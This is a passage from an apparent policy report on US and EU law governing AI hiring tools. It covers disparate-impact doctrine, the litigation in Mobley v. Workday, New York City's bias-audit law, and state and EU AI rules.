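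The opinion also objects to the guidelines' requirements for validation studies. It counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion validity, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity, and argues that the typical employer can't understand them. This objection is fair for a small firm with one personality test, but weaker for a vendor that scores millions of people and employs psychologists and statisticians.

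The opinion also states that disparate impact law protects majority groups as well as minorities. On that view, men could bring a claim over a tool like the AI interview scorer in the study by Avery and colleagues, which shortlisted them less often than women. The opinion also describes race-neutral changes made to alter the racial balance as intentional discrimination. Read literally, this would cover a vendor that removes a game feature because Black players score lower on it, even though the finished model never receives data on anyone's race.

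Vendors can reply by citing *Ricci* itself, where the majority wrote that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. New Haven erred by discarding results after candidates had studied for the exam and relied on it. De-biasing a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test, but retraining it after seeing real applicants' results is harder to classify, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

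### What the critics answer

On 1 July 2026 a group of former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal, which the law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials point out that Title VII has since 1964 banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, which is language about effects. They also say that the opinion relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that Justice Scalia wrote alone, and that it offers no evidence that disparate-impact law pushes employers to decide by race.

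Their reading of the statute is well supported. Title VII places the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favour largely reverses that. *Griggs* also held that good intentions don't make an unjustified test lawful. The opinion attributes this holding to Duke Power's record of segregation, but the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had not acted with discriminatory intent.

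The former officials understate the concern about incentives. The US Employment Service scored applicants relative to others of their own race, and New Haven discarded an exam. But Congress banned within-group scoring in the same 1991 Act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so it evidently thought the law could ban that practice and still hold employers liable for disparate impact.

The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the new reading would make it easier for employers to exclude capable workers. The former officials make a similar point about technology. They call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems, and think the opinion would let employers use AI tools that nobody has validated. That result follows fairly directly from the presumption that selection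 procedures are job-related.

The Supreme Court could still agree with the opinion. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it narrowed a section of the Voting Rights Act that Congress had written to cover discriminatory results. A violation now requires circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel wants Title VII narrowed in the same way. The former officials reply that *Callais* concerned drawing electoral districts by race, which is very different from an employer's choice of test.

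### Are the Uniform Guidelines still in force?

The EEOC's interpretive guidelines appear to still be in force, though probably not for long. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule rescinding them in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. There was no sign of a published final rule by early December, and the agenda's dates are only estimates.

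The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, has moved faster and removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the effective date is 31 July 2026, and agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. The Labor Department's own copy of the guidelines, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026. The EEOC has said its rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

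Rescinding the guidelines would not change Title VII. Private applicants could still sue for disparate impact, and employers would still have to justify their tests. But employers would lose the standard method for doing so, which had also given them some protection, as National Law Review points out. Courts might keep using the guidelines' validation principles because they draw on decades of research and earlier rulings. An employer that discards its validation studies could therefore later need them in court.

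The loss of data may be more serious for applicants. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep records that could reveal a biased screen by letting people compare selection rates by race, sex and ethnicity. Without those records, an applicant might have a good claim but no way to complete the first step. The EEOC (2026) also proposed in July to stop collecting annual workforce reports, in which private employers with 100 or more staff count employees by job category, race and sex. Those reports would not reveal a biased screen, because they leave out rejected applicants.

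Federal agencies used to investigate on behalf of people who couldn't afford a lawyer, and the EEOC could demand an employer's records before any lawsuit. Now that the agencies have withdrawn, enforcement depends on private lawyers, who need cases large enough to pay for themselves. Vendors that screen millions of applicants are therefore attractive targets.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software for managing job applications, which it says more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports that he sued the company in 2023, alleging that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

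Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. Workday was none of these to Mobley, but the statute defines an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court for northern California, allowed the case to continue on the basis that Workday could be an agent of the employers that used its software. If the software recommended some applicants and rejected others, as Mobley alleged, then employers had delegated to Workday a job that personnel departments traditionally did. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be an agent on this reasoning, because the employer decides how to use the spreadsheet. Lin rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency.

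At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the ruling doesn't establish that Workday rejected anybody.

On 16 May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified a collective action for the age claim, which lets the plaintiffs notify people with similar claims that they can opt in. More than 15,000 people have joined. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday. *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) describes these as claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law.

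The plaintiffs now also want to represent classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. A class action covers everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so it could include far more people than have joined so far. On 10 November 2026 Workday filed papers opposing these classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

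Workday's main argument is that the applicants have too little in common. The case concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. None is an assessment in this report's sense, because none requires applicants to do anything new. Workday says that two companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Recruiters then choose whom to reject, so Workday argues that a court would have to judge job by job whether the company acted as an agent.

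The company also says there is no evidence its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000. Of the employers mentioned in the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 had switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants reported the same rejections and silence from both. This is a good reason not to infer from a hundred rejections that an algorithm must be responsible. It doesn't show that the features treat groups equally where employers used them, which would require comparing the groups' scores.

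That comparison may be difficult for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse it because the data the company handed over contain no ages, and the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. An employer that never asks applicants' ages has one less way to discriminate, but nobody can then easily check whether it did. The plaintiffs might estimate ages from graduation dates, though some estimates would be wrong.

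Vendor liability would be practical for applicants. Without it, someone rejected by 100 employers would have to sue each of them, and few employers could explain or repair a model they had bought. But the vendor may not control what matters, such as the cut-off or the jobs for which an employer uses the test. Holding vendors responsible for design and employers for use would reflect what each controls better than blaming either for everything, though US law does not clearly divide liability this way.

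Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members could still sue individually, though few would find it worth the cost. If she certifies the classes, Workday will face a much larger claim and more pressure to settle. A settlement could end the case before any court decides whether the software discriminated.

### Other claims against vendors

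Applicants have also tried using laws that don't require proof of a group disparity. In January 2026 two jobseekers sued Eightfold AI, a company that scores how well applicants match a job, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. The Act regulates companies that compile reports about people for lenders, landlords and employers. It gives people the right to see reports about them and dispute mistakes, and it requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a report before rejecting them because of it. The jobseekers argue that Eightfold's scores are such reports.

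If they succeed, applicants could learn their scores and correct false information without needing statistics about race or sex. The theory fits a company that gathers outside information about applicants better than one that scores a game an applicant has just played for an employer. Applicants have also sued HireVue over the facial scans in its older video interviews, under an Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. Neither theory would help an applicant whose score is unfair but accurate and disclosed.

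The complaints described earlier against Aon and against HireVue and Intuit rely on discrimination law. In 2025, an applicant also sued the broadcaster Sirius XM over alleged racial bias in screening software from the vendor iCIMS. He sued only the employer, which is the more conventional course because Title VII plainly covers employers, even when they buy their software from a vendor.

### New York City's audit law

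Courts apply disparate-impact law after somebody has sued, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure pass rates in advance. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

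The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. There is no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a figure of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The employer must still obey discrimination law, and the published figure could be used as evidence against it. The audit doesn't cover age or disability, and it doesn't test whether the tool predicts performance.

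Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because many may not use such tools, and the city defines them narrowly. The law applies only if a tool's output replaces human discretion or substantially assists it. The city takes this to mean that the output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions reached in other ways. An employer whose recruiters consider the score alongside other factors can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply. Wright and colleagues called the result null compliance because an outsider can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing has broken the law.

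Employers with poor ratios have an incentive not to publish them, because publishing invites a lawsuit. An employer that doesn't publish risks a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts separately, so the penalties could add up, but only if someone enforces the law.

In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in about two years. It reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because applicants who never receive a notice have no reason to suspect that they should have.

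Local Law 144 has still been useful, because without it Gerchick and colleagues would have had no published audits to examine. But because of the weaknesses they found, even a published audit may not show how one employer's applicants fare.

### Illinois, California, Colorado and the European Union

Other jurisdictions have mostly chosen duties that don't depend on a published audit:

| Rule | Main requirement | Who must comply | Start date |
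|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit, published summary, notice to candidates | Employers and employment agencies | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| California, civil-rights regulations | No discriminatory use of automated systems; keep records for four years | Employers and their agents | 1 October 2025 |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment | No use of AI that has a discriminatory effect; notice of AI use | Employers | 1 January 2026 |
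| Colorado, AI Act as passed in 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination, impact assessments, chance to appeal | Developers and users of the system | Moved from 1 February to 30 June 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Risk management, suitable data, documentation, human oversight | Providers and users of the system | 2 August 2026 in the original text; postponement proposed |

Illinois law covers recruitment, hiring and promotion, and bans using postcodes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Liability depends on effects, so an applicant doesn't have to prove intent, and the Justice Department's opinion about Title VII doesn't change that. An older Illinois law, in force since 2020, requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to explain how the AI works, obtain consent and delete a recording within 30 days if the applicant asks.

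California's regulations come closest to describing the assessments used in job screening. They list tests, puzzles and games that measure reaction time, personality or "cultural fit", and state that measuring reaction time may discriminate against people with certain disabilities. An employer may therefore have to offer another test to someone whose hand condition slows their clicking. Courts can also consider whether the employer tested for bias, how recently and thoroughly it did so, and what it did about the results, so an employer gains little from testing if it ignores a gap it finds between groups.

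Under the regulations, agents include those who screen applicants on an employer's behalf, even when software does the screening. The California Supreme Court had already held in *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023) that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's discrimination law if it has at least five employees. Vendors are therefore more exposed to liability in California than under Title VII, where their liability remains unsettled. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to tell applicants when software substantially replaces human judgement in hiring and, in some cases, to let them opt out.

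Colorado's act was the most ambitious of the state laws when it passed in 2024. It placed duties on both the companies that develop high-risk systems and those that use them, and it let rejected applicants correct their data and appeal to a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce it. Lawmakers postponed it in August 2025 amid pressure to narrow it, and a December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled it out for criticism. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but employers should check the act's current text and effective date before assuming that the original version binds them.

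In the EU, discrimination law already bans neutral practices that put a group at a particular disadvantage without an adequate justification. The AI Act adds product rules for systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates, which it classes as high-risk. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider is responsible for risk management, the quality of training data, technical documentation and human oversight. The employer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and tell candidates about it. The Act also covers non-European vendors if employers use the results in the EU, and fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

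These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment. The ban on inferring emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025, and the Commission's guidance extends it to job candidates. The ban would rule out some of the facial analysis that vendors once sold.

The AI Act sets no minimum impact ratio, and providers of most hiring tools check their own compliance. The Act does help with a problem American auditors often face, a lack of demographic data. European data-protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity and health, but the Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it under strict safeguards, only where they need it to detect and correct bias. Providers would still have to obtain the information, and applicants may not want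 to give it to a company that is scoring them.
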